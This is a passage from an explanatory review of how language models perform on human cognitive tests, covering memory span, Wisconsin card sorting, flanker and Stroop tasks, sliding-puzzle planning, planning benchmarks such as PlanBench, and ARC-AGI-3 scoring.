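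Huang and colleagues anticipate the workspace reply and reject it, pointing out that schools still test arithmetic despite calculators to find out what pupils can do alone. This is reasonable for judging whether the network itself has a human-like ability. But someone who wants to know whether a system can keep a secret, or follow a plan through a long game, should test the model together with its harness and notes. By that measure, the hidden-number failures are at least partly due to software design.

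### A man who could repeat 79 digits

A very long digit span does not imply a good general memory in people either. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes an undergraduate, S.F., who started with an ordinary span of seven digits. After more than 230 hours of practice over about 20 months, he could repeat 79 digits heard at one per second.

S.F. was a keen runner, and he learned to turn groups of three or four digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later added ages and dates, and arranged the groups into larger ones. When the researchers switched from digits to consonants, his span dropped to about six. He had learned to use long-term memory for digits, but his short-term memory had not grown.

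A transformer's copying is less specialised than S.F.'s method, since it works on letters and words as well as digits. But his case shows that a long memory span can depend on a method that helps little with other tasks. Someone who knew only his digit span of 79 would have greatly overestimated his memory for letters.

S.F. also carried what he had learned from one session to the next, which none of the tests in this section measures in models. A model's parameters stay fixed during these tests, so it could repeat thousands of lists and start the next conversation no better at the task, unless someone trained it further or gave it notes from the earlier sessions.

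The closest of these tests is a word-learning task in Hou and colleagues' study, which presents the same 16 words five times and tests recall after each presentation. People recalled about 7 words the first time and gained roughly 1.5 with each repetition. The models recalled 13.5 the first time and then got slightly worse. The researchers do not treat these scores as measuring learning or retention, because the list stayed in the models' context windows and the "delays" before later questions were only labels in the text.

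Chat products can store facts and preferences from one conversation for the model to retrieve in later ones. According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT in February 2024, and xAI, Anthropic and Google had followed by mid-2025. The digit-span, operation-span, reading-span and n-back scores do not measure how well these features work.

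## Switching rules and ignoring distractions

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is the standard test of rule switching in people. A model taking it can look back at every earlier card, but has to work out the sorting rule from feedback, and do so again when the feedback changes. A long context window therefore helps much less on this test than it does with repeating a list. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) make this point in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* to defend giving the test to models.

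### Persisting with a rule and never settling on one

The player sorts cards onto four piles, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. A card with two red crosses belongs on the first pile if the rule is colour, the second if it is number and the third if it is shape. The experimenter tells the player only whether each choice was right. In the run below, the rule changes from colour to shape after the second card. The last three columns show which rule each of three imaginary players followed.

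| Turn | Card | Correct rule | Careful player | Persisting player | Unsettled player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two red crosses | colour | colour, right | colour, right | colour, right |
| 2 | four green triangles | colour | colour, right | colour, right | number, wrong |
| 3 | one yellow star | shape | colour, wrong | colour, wrong | shape, right |
| 4 | three blue triangles | shape | number, wrong | colour, wrong | number, wrong |
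| 5 | two yellow circles | shape | shape, right | colour, wrong | colour, wrong |
| 6 | one green cross | shape | shape, right | colour, wrong | number, wrong |

The careful player could not have avoided the mistake on turn 3 and had an even chance of making another on turn 4. Perfect play therefore averages one and a half errors per rule change. With a new rule every 10 to 15 cards, that comes to about 88% correct.

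The other two players both get two cards out of six right, but for different reasons. One keeps using colour after it has stopped working, which psychologists call perseveration, while the other drops rules that are still working. A player can therefore perseverate rarely and still play poorly. In *CogJev* (2026), the model Laya made fewer perseverative errors than Llama (15% against 29%) but also sorted fewer cards correctly (25% against 31%).

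### Low scores from models that answer at once

De Langis and colleagues gave 102 cards to the six models from their memory tests and to two Qwen models that can also process images. With instructions adapted from those for people, accuracy ranged from 12% for Gemma-2-9B to 41% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Healthy adults score about 77%. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an earlier study by Kennedy and Nowak (2024), in which GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted 25.1% of cards correctly after a rule change, about what random choice among four piles would achieve.

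De Langis and colleagues (2026) tested small models of an earlier generation, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and compressed the larger ones to fit their hardware. The scores are weak evidence of how well the leading models of 2026 would perform.

The researchers then added instructions telling the model to keep its rule after "correct", try a different one after "incorrect", and ignore all but the latest messages. Anyone who followed this strategy exactly would make about two errors per rule change and get roughly 84% right. The models got 28% to 50%. Llama-3.1-70B improved most among the larger models, from 31% to 50%, while Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse than before. Putting the same advice under headings raised Qwen2-72B to 52% but cut Gemma-2-27B from 41% to 20%.

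The models could not carry out a strategy that the prompt gave them, so thinking of one was not their main difficulty. To follow the strategy, a model has to compare its last answer with the last card to see which rule it used, then apply that rule or a different one to the new card. That is probably a lot to do without writing any of it down.

It is less clear which of the two kinds of mistake the models were making. In the published paper, only 2% to 9% of the models' answers with the basic instructions were perseverative errors and 52% to 81% were other errors, compared with 12% and 9% for humans. This suggests that the models never settled on a rule. But an earlier version of the work, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), reports perseverative rates of 31% to 50% for the same six models, also on 102 cards. A model that picked among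 the three rules at random would use the previous one about a third of the time, so the published rates are surprisingly low and may reflect a narrower definition of the error.

By the earlier version's count, Gemma-2-9B looks like a random player, with 27% of its answers correct, 36% following the old rule and 36% other errors. Qwen2-7B looks more like a player that sticks to the old rule, since half its answers followed that rule and only 6% were other errors. In both versions, the models did not improve as they saw more cards under the same rule. In the earlier version, accuracy also fell as the game went on.

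### Models that match people at card sorting

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, by Guangfu Hao and colleagues, reports much better results for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each game had 64 cards, and the rule changed after ten correct answers in a row. The researchers varied whether the model saw pictures or text descriptions of the cards, and whether it answered immediately or reasoned in writing first. Each model played ten games in each condition, and 30 adults played for comparison.

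When the models answered immediately from text, they made about 39 or 40 errors per game and got only 37% to 39% of the cards right, close to the scores in de Langis and colleagues' paper. When they reasoned first, they got 84% to 87% right, compared with 85% for people. The two studies' results are therefore similar for models that answer immediately and differ mostly on written reasoning.

Model age does not explain the difference, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in the same year as Qwen2-72B. De Langis and colleagues also tried written reasoning, but their card-sorting scores for it come from two models with only 8 billion parameters each. The Llama-based one scored 14% to 30%, no better than the ordinary version. Qwen3-8B reached 47% with the human instructions and 53% with the strategy. Its reasoning sometimes went against the advice, as when it was told that its last answer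 was correct and its reasoning still raised the possibility that the rule had changed. Other reasoning included invented cards or ran past a limit of 30,000 tokens. Written reasoning probably makes the game manageable for a model that reasons well enough to keep track of the evidence, which these two did not.

The prompt also affected performance. Hao and colleagues told the models that the rule would be number, colour or shape, and never a combination. Without being told that combinations were ruled out, Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 2.6 runs of ten correct answers per game, down from 4.8, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. People completed 4.73, though their instructions were written for human participants. But explicit rules were not enough on their own. De Langis and colleagues' strategy prompt also spelled them out, and their models still did badly.

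Because the models may have read about this famous test in training, the researchers disguised it as a game about classifying alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The results were much the same, so memorised descriptions of the original test are unlikely to explain the high scores.

Some models found images harder than text. When reasoning in writing, GPT-4o completed 2.5 runs per game from images and 4.6 from text, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost equally well with both. Hao and colleagues think that a model occasionally misreads a card and gets confusing feedback as a result, which can send it back to searching for a rule. De Langis and colleagues saw no strong advantage for either format, but their models may have scored too low to reveal one.

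Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with written reasoning. A rule changed after five correct answers in a row. If a player needed *g* cards to finish a rule, the score for that rule was

*S* = 5 / *g*

and the score for the game was the average over all the rules, with zero for any the player did not finish. A careful player needs six or seven cards after a change, which averages about 0.77, unless the player learns to expect the change or gets help from a card that fits two rules. Eleven people averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves. The second figure is the fairer comparison, because the models could see theirs.

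On text versions of the game, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. The researchers concluded that rule switching was easier for current models than the other two abilities they tested, abstract pattern reasoning and keeping track of hidden tokens. Scores were lower with images and when the background colour became a fourth possible rule. Most of the weaker models' errors on images came after they had found the right rule, when they drifted away from it or went back to one that the feedback had already ruled out. Notes restating the current guess and the latest feedback seemed to help with the hardest images, though the improvement was just short of statistical significance.

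The human sample was tiny, but together with the 2025 results, this finding is good evidence that capable models can switch rules as well as people when they read text and reason in writing. It is harder to say how well they can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

### The flanker test

The flanker test measures how well a person ignores nearby distractions. In de Langis and colleagues' version, the model gives one answer if the middle letter of a string is X or C and another if it is B or V. The outer letters have the same answer as the middle letter in "XXCXX" but a different one in "BBCBB". The researchers used 32 strings of five to eleven letters.

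The models were nearly perfect when the letters agreed. When the letters conflicted, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, compared with 93% to 96% for people. Guessing would give 50%. The models were not simply following the outer letters, because a model that always did so would get every conflicting string wrong. Even when the models answered correctly, they gave the right answer a lower probability if the letters conflicted.

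Written reasoning raised accuracy on conflicting strings from 47% to 91% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 64% to 98.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reasoning ran to several hundred tokens or more for a task that takes a person less than half a second, and it was just as long when the letters agreed. One model considered whether the middle letter might not be "the exact center, but the third in the sequence". In the 2025 version, de Langis and colleagues had already suggested that models might have trouble with the idea of a centre. A model may have to count to the middle of an eleven-letter string, which a person can see at a glance. Some of the errors could therefore be failures to find the letter, with distraction playing a smaller part.

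Hou and colleagues ran a similar test with arrows in place of letters. Even when the arrows agreed, only 18 of the 54 models they tested did better than chance, so the results for the other 36 are very weak evidence about distraction. In those 18, conflicting arrows raised the error rate by about 32 percentage points more than they did in people.

The battery also included a test of withholding a response, in which the model had to write PRESS for one colour and WITHHOLD for any other. The nine largest models never pressed when they should have withheld, whereas people did so 21% of the time. Much of the test's difficulty for people comes from having to respond quickly, and the models had no time limit.

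### The Stroop test

In June 2026, news outlets reported that leading AI models had failed the Stroop test, in which a person has to name the ink colour of a word like RED printed in blue. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) had posted the underlying study, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, in March 2025, and *PNAS Nexus* published it fifteen months later. The main experiment used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were no longer leading models by June 2026.

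The models received images of lists of 1 to 40 words and had to read the words or name their colours. Some lists had matching words and colours, some had conflicting ones, and some mixed the two. Others used office words or rows of Xs, which do not name a colour. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that on conflicting lists, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with 5 words, 57% with 10, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 76% correctly with 20 words and 24% with 40. People stay at around 95% even in sessions of up to an hour.

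EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test* reports that accuracy on the mismatched words in mixed lists fell to nearly zero. It also describes a trial in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten mismatched words with no instructions. The model identified it as a Stroop test and began listing the colours, but got three of the ten wrong.

Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that the models named the colours of the rows of Xs almost perfectly. They could evidently see the colours, and made the errors because they defaulted to reading the words.

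In September 2025, the researchers ran a smaller test with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they describe the improvement as slight. But when GPT-5's "Thinking" mode wrote and ran a program to find the colours, it made no mistakes.

Patel and colleagues do not count this as passing, and Patel takes the same view of written reasoning. The Stroop test is meant to measure whether someone can suppress an automatic response, and a person could also avoid having to do so by blurring their vision. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure the network's first response. It is less convincing for card sorting, where people can think about what the feedback means and the difficulty is working out the rule.

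The researchers argue that the errors come from the design of transformers. Self-attention can give a distracting word less weight, they say, but has no separate mechanism that enforces the goal and shuts the word out. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it doesn't compare transformers with and without such a mechanism. Patel told Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task". He expected that more training data would let models handle longer lists, but he would regard that as a skill specific to the task, not general control.

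Hou and colleagues' results are also evidence against a limit that applies to every transformer. They replaced the ink with a written colour label, which the model had to name while ignoring the word. When word and label conflicted rather than agreed, accuracy fell from 93% to 56% across 54 models, and from 98% to 93% in people. But in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the drop was only about 4 points larger than in people, and the margin of error included no difference. None of these nine used written reasoning. A text label is easier to read than coloured ink in a picture of 40 words, so this result does not show that the same models would perform well on Patel and colleagues' long lists.

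The wording of the question matters too. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used 100 images and the question "What color is the word in this image?", which could refer to either the ink or the colour that the word names. Most of the models did markedly worse when the ink conflicted with the word's meaning. This interference persisted in Qwen2-VL-7B under two different prompts, but its size depended on how specific the prompt was.

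### Do memory and control go together in models?

People with larger working-memory spans tend to do somewhat better at card sorting. De Langis and colleagues did not find this link in models. In the 2025 version of their work, the larger model in each family could reverse longer lists than the smaller one, but it was not consistently better at switching rules or ignoring distractions. Card-sorting accuracy was 43% for the small Llama model and 39% for the large one, and 44% and 40% for the small and large Qwen models. Only in the Gemma family was the larger model more accurate, at 43% compared with 27%. On conflicting flanker strings, models of every size scored between 40% and 60%.

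This is weak evidence that the link is missing. A correlation can appear only if the scores differ, and in the published card-sorting results, five of the six models scored between 30% and 32%. If a test is too hard for nearly all the models, it cannot show which of them have better control.

Hou and colleagues tested 54 models, which gave them a much better chance of finding a link. Digit span and Stroop scores correlated at 0.44 across the models, compared with 0.06 in a group of human volunteers. Model size probably accounts for much of the correlation across models. Larger models tended to do better on many of the 13 tasks, and the main pattern in the scores correlated at about 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

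The pattern still differed from the human one. Digit span and n-back, both tests of working memory, correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models. Hou and colleagues also tested whether a model's scores on other tasks in the same psychological group, such as memory or control, helped predict its score on a given task after accounting for its general level of performance. The improvement was small and unreliable, and about 15% of random groupings of the tasks did at least as well. A model's score on one control test may therefore do little to predict its score on another.

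## Planning a sequence of moves

In card sorting, the player learns after every card whether the choice was right. Planning tasks usually don't give this feedback after each move. A bad move may cause no trouble until several moves later, and the right move can seem to undo progress, so a planner has to judge each move by what it leads to.

Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, give the standard definition. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, is legal only in certain states, and changes the state in a fixed way. A plan is a sequence of legal actions, a₁ to aₙ, that leads from the starting state to one that meets the goal. Its cost is

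c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ)

and an optimal plan has the lowest cost possible. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025) explains that most planning programs treat the states as points on a map and the moves as roads between them, and then look for a route.

### Two sliding puzzles

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three grid with one gap. A state is an arrangement of the tiles. A legal move slides an adjacent tile into the gap, and every move counts as 1.

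```
start      goal
1 2 3      1 2 3
4 _ 6      4 5 6
7 5 8      7 8 _
```

A player can estimate how far a position is from the goal by adding up how many squares each tile is from its proper place. Here tiles 5 and 8 are each one square away, so the distance is 2. Sliding the 5 up and the 8 left solves the puzzle. Each move lowers the distance by one, so a player who always reduced it would succeed.

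That rule fails on this board:

```
1 3 6
4 5 2
7 _ 8
```

The distance is 5, because tiles 3, 6 and 8 are each one square away and tile 2 is two squares away. Sliding the 8 left lowers the distance to 4, but every move from there raises it again. The right move is to slide the 5 down, which moves a correctly placed tile out of position and raises the distance to 6. Sliding the 2, 6, 3, 2, 5 and 8 then solves the puzzle, in seven moves total.

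A* search, a method from 1968 that many planning programs use, deals with this by adding the number of moves made so far, *g*, to the estimated distance left, *h*:

*f* = *g* + *h*

The search always continues from the position with the lowest total. Each move shifts one tile by one square, so it reduces the distance by at most one, and *h* therefore never overestimates the number of moves left.

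| Tiles moved so far | *g* | *h* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 8, 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 8, 2, 6, 3, then 1 or 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The search tries the 8 first, but the total on that path rises to 7 and then 9. After the 5, the total stays at 7 all the way to the goal. The search can go back and take that path because it recorded the positions it passed over.

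### Tracking, searching and carrying out a procedure

Solving the puzzle without touching the board requires state tracking, which is knowing where every tile is after each imagined move. It also requires search, which is comparing several continuations and returning to an earlier one when a path turns out badly. A player who already knows a method, such as completing the top row first, can search less but must carry it out without mistakes. A mistake in any of these can leave the puzzle unsolved, so a low score alone does not show where the mistake occurred.

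*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) isolated the last skill by giving models the whole plan. The prompt listed words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, and had to add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but when it answered directly, more than half its runs contained an error within 15 turns.

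Small errors add up here as they do in copying a long list. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it has an even chance of completing

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

steps without a mistake. That comes to 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. In the experiment, accuracy also fell as the run went on, partly because models made more mistakes when earlier mistakes were in their context. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer.

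These results bear on a 2025 dispute about the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models failed once the puzzle had enough disks, and described their abilities as an "illusion of thinking". But *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks, each determined by a simple procedure. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models started correctly, so they probably knew the procedure and made mistakes while carrying it out. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which models were asked to write a program that prints the 15-disk solution. They were highly accurate and used under 5,000 tokens.

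*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated some of the experiments and concluded that limits on output length explain only part of the failure. The format could also inflate the models' scores, since *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) notes that a model asked for the whole solution at once might reproduce one from its training data. Either way, the Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search, and randomly arranged sliding puzzles are a better one.

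### The 8-puzzle study

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, the smaller GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B on 50 random 8-puzzles. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable arrangements, and the hardest need 31 moves. The models had to list all their moves without running code. A solution of any length counted, but an illegal move or a return to an earlier position ended the attempt.

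The first prompt gave only the rules. The second added three examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the third showed the same examples solved by a search that used the summed distance. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles with the rules alone, 22% with the reasoning examples and 30% with the search examples. GPT-5-mini also solved 8% with the rules alone but did worse with examples. Gemini solved one puzzle across all three prompts, and Llama solved none.

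Illegal moves caused most of Gemini's and Llama's failures. In one attempt, Gemini slid the 6 down from the position 2 1 3 / 6 4 7 / _ 5 8. The 2 should have stayed in the corner, but in the next board Gemini wrote, it had moved down too. Gemini's list of moves didn't include this extra move, so the next move on the list was illegal. Gemini failed to track the state of the puzzle even though it was writing down every board.

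After a failure, the models got up to three more attempts, starting from the last legal position. Depending on the condition, they received no feedback, a description of the mistake, or that description plus the length of the shortest solution. With the search examples and the most detailed feedback, GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68%. Its solutions took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average, and used 49 moves when 21 would have been enough. Gemini and GPT-5-mini peaked at 18%, and both reached that figure without any feedback. Restarting from a legal position probably helped these two models more than feedback did.

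Finally, the researchers used a checker to take over much of the state tracking. At each turn, the model received the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, and replied with one number. The software made the move and prompted the model again, up to 50 times. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every game, Gemini in 92% of games and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually continued to the move limit, making about 47 moves per puzzle but reducing the distance by only about six.

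Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models are weak at search even when they don't have to track the state. But the checker also took away information that helps with search, because the models could not see which positions they had already visited and had no record of the plan behind their earlier moves. The prompt asked for the move that "makes the most progress toward the goal", which on the second board above could easily suggest sliding the 8. A model that worked out a complete solution at every turn would still have succeeded, so the models evidently did not do this. The result does not show how well they could have searched with a record of their earlier moves.

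Models sometimes do better when they play move by move. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) let models make moves on logic puzzles, check the board for broken rules and correct their mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning improved from 28.6% to 33.3% on the same 84 puzzles, and a model without extended reasoning gained 30 percentage points.

### Larger puzzles in October 2026

Eleven months after the 8-puzzle study, Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested seven newer models on four-by-four boards, some with fixed blocks in the way. The models had to write the shortest complete solution in one answer, without tools or feedback. The score separates different kinds of failure:

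score = *R* × *Q* × *E*

Each model wrote 960 plans for boards that need 10 to 40 moves. *R* is the share of plans with no illegal moves, and *Q* is the share of those legal plans that reach the goal. *E* is the shortest possible plan length divided by the actual length, averaged over the successful plans.

| Model | *R* | *Q* | *E* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 0.830 | 0.830 |
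| Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 85.0% | 0.558 | 0.466 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 0.541 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 63.0% | 0.629 | 0.377 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 0.615 | 0.344 |

Illegal moves, the main problem for several models in 2025, had nearly disappeared. Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every board, including another set that needed 50 or 60 moves. Their remaining weakness was efficiency. Astra found a shortest solution only 27% of the time, and on the longest boards it averaged 71 more moves than necessary.

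The two studies are not directly comparable. Cheng and Ling used only boards on which some shortest solution lowers the distance at every move, so that they could be certain of the shortest length. This excludes boards like the second one above, where the right move first raises the distance. They also do not state how much reasoning the models could do before answering. Even so, perfect scores on plans of up to 60 moves are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models cannot plan without tools.

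Models do worse when they have to plan from pictures. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the player rearranges lettered blocks by swapping them with an empty cell. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 51% of these episodes and in 50% across five visual planning tasks, while human scores on an earlier release of the test ranged from 83% to 100%. Astra also missed about 40% of the questions that were only about a picture, so some of its planning failures may have come from misreading the scene.

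### Planning without written steps

A reasoning model can write out a search before it answers. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how far models can plan when they have to answer in a single pass through the network.

The paper uses star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central point. Suppose the branches from S are A–B–C and D–E–F, and the target is F. The model has to name the first point on the branch to F. All the points next to S look alike, so the model has to work backwards from F to E and then to D, which is the answer. The paper counts this as three steps. It leaves out branches of two points because an induction head could solve those with one lookup.

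The researchers trained models on graphs of a single depth and gave them only the correct final answer. A tiny transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to plan three steps ahead, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. OpenAI does not offer this training for GPT-5.4, but the model reached seven steps with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off. These figures are generous because a model passed a depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

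Larger models were much better at handling more branches. Qwen2.5-7B perfectly solved graphs with ten branches of three points each, or 31 points in total, which the tiny transformer could not do. But GPT-4o failed to learn graphs with two branches of six points each, which have only 13 points.

Depth is difficult partly because each lookup needs the result of the one before it, whereas a network can compare many branches in parallel. But the tiny transformer did no better with more layers, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps when their training mixed easy and hard problems. The researchers therefore blame the training signal. A model that traces four of six steps correctly may still do no better than chance at naming the right first point, in which case training gives it almost no indication that it is making progress.

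Models find it harder to discover a strategy than to execute it. Models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on at most five steps could apply what they had learned to problems of up to eight. When these models made errors at greater depths, they often picked a point on the correct branch but stopped before reaching its beginning. Errors of this kind made up 95% of the total for Qwen2.5-7B.

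The limit largely disappeared when the researchers taught models to write the steps down. After only 20 training updates, models could solve graphs that needed 20 steps, the most that the researchers tried. Greater scale had helped far less, with GPT-4o managing only two more steps than the tiny transformer. The study did not include the GPT-6 models, but it is good evidence of a limit on what models learn to do in this task without writing out their reasoning. It does not show a similar limit on models that can write it out.

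### Where models stand on planning benchmarks

Early tests gave good reasons for pessimism. PlanBench, which researchers at Arizona State University developed in 2022, includes Blocksworld, a set of problems about rearranging stacks of blocks. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), 39 of 50 people found a valid plan for one of these problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the problems, and that none reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same problems with misleading names. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 23.6% of a set of problems with 6 to 20 blocks each. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every plain and disguised problem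 in about a quarter of a second each.

The best models now get close to perfect scores on PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025, revised 2026), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% to 99% of the problems in four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, while GPT-5.4 solved only 7% to 49%. Some of this gap may be due to how much each model reasoned before answering. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem.

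*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) describes a much harder test, with 360 new problems based on the 2023 International Planning Competition, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the best conventional planner solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Of the earlier models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

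When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. Its reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure, so it may have drawn on methods from its training. But on the four it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems than before. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems overall. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core, often for only seconds, whereas the language models needed far more computing power and energy. Planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

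Smaller models have progressed unevenly. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed open models of up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Larger model size and written reasoning improved results on questions about which moves are legal and what they change, but helped little with whether a state can be reached at all or which conditions every plan must pass through. The scores best fitted a formula that multiplies the chances of success on the two abilities, so strength in one could not make up for weakness in the other. For seven of the eight models with a working setup, recording the search in files did not raise overall accuracy above that of ordinary written reasoning.

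### Is the model or the tool doing the planning?

The main reply to these failures is that models solve many of the problems when they can reason at length or run a search program. Written reasoning is the easier case to judge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares software that tracks a board for a model to the paper a person might use. A model that writes the notes itself still has to update the board, choose which moves to explore and decide when to turn back, so it seems fair to say that it is planning, just as a person working on paper is.

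In La Malfa and colleagues' system, the language model translates a description of the problem into a formal language, repairs errors in the translation and passes it to an external planner such as Fast Downward, which searches for a solution. This raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33% to 100%. GPT-5.4 had to interpret the problem well enough to state it exactly, but it didn't have to do the search. The result is therefore strong evidence of what the combined system can do, but almost no evidence of whether GPT-5.4 can search.

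Schepanowski and Ling excluded code from their study because, they argue, if a model writes a standard search program for the 8-puzzle, the test measures its coding and hides any weakness in planning. This makes sense for a puzzle whose solution methods appear in textbooks, but it is less persuasive when the model has to work out something new about the problem to make the search succeed.

*LeanPlan* is an example of that. For each of 13 families of problems, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a rule for estimating the remaining cost, together with a computer-checked proof that the rule never overestimates. One family is about a lift that takes passengers to their floors. The model's estimate was

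*h* = 2*W* + *R* + *F*

where *W* is the number of people waiting, *R* the number riding and *F* the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. Each waiting passenger has to get in and out, each rider only has to get out, and the lift has to reach every floor on the list. With two people waiting, one riding and three floors to visit, at least eight actions remain.

A* then used the rules to find shortest plans for new problems, with no further calls to the model. It solved 348 of 1,170 problems, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading conventional planner. Three of the problem families had not been public before the experiments, so the model is unlikely to have copied the rules for them from its training data. A* found each plan, but the model worked out what makes one position closer to the goal than another, which had usually required a human expert. The model therefore shares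 credit for the planning, since its contribution made the difference between the two systems.

A search program also needs an exact statement of the moves and the goal, which the puzzles in this section come with. In an unfamiliar game, an agent may have to work out the rules before it can search. In *Schema* (2026), the agent writes a program that imitates the game, then uses that program to search for plans.

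## Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026 to measure how efficiently an AI system can learn something new.

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The grid changes only when the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. Random moves sometimes complete the first, while later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that they bounce off each other and that some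 pursue goals.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains how to solve one of the games, cd82. A player can discover with a few presses that one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player must also guess that the pattern in the top-left corner is the target, and then work out which way to turn the container before dipping it. The game therefore requires a player to explore, learn the rules, guess the goal and plan, and a player who is weak at only one of these can still score nothing.

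### How the scoring works

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the player's moves with a human baseline. If the baseline is *h* moves and the player takes *a* moves, the score for the level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

A player who takes 40 moves on a level with a baseline of 20 gets (20/40)², or 25% of the credit. In official runs, the software stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of moves, so a model that finishes a level just within that limit gets about 4%. An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves count, so reasoning longer between them doesn't lower a model's score.

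Later levels carry more weight. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. A player who completes the first three levels at twice the baseline and then gets stuck scores 25% × (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 7%. Even perfect play on those three levels would earn only 29%, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

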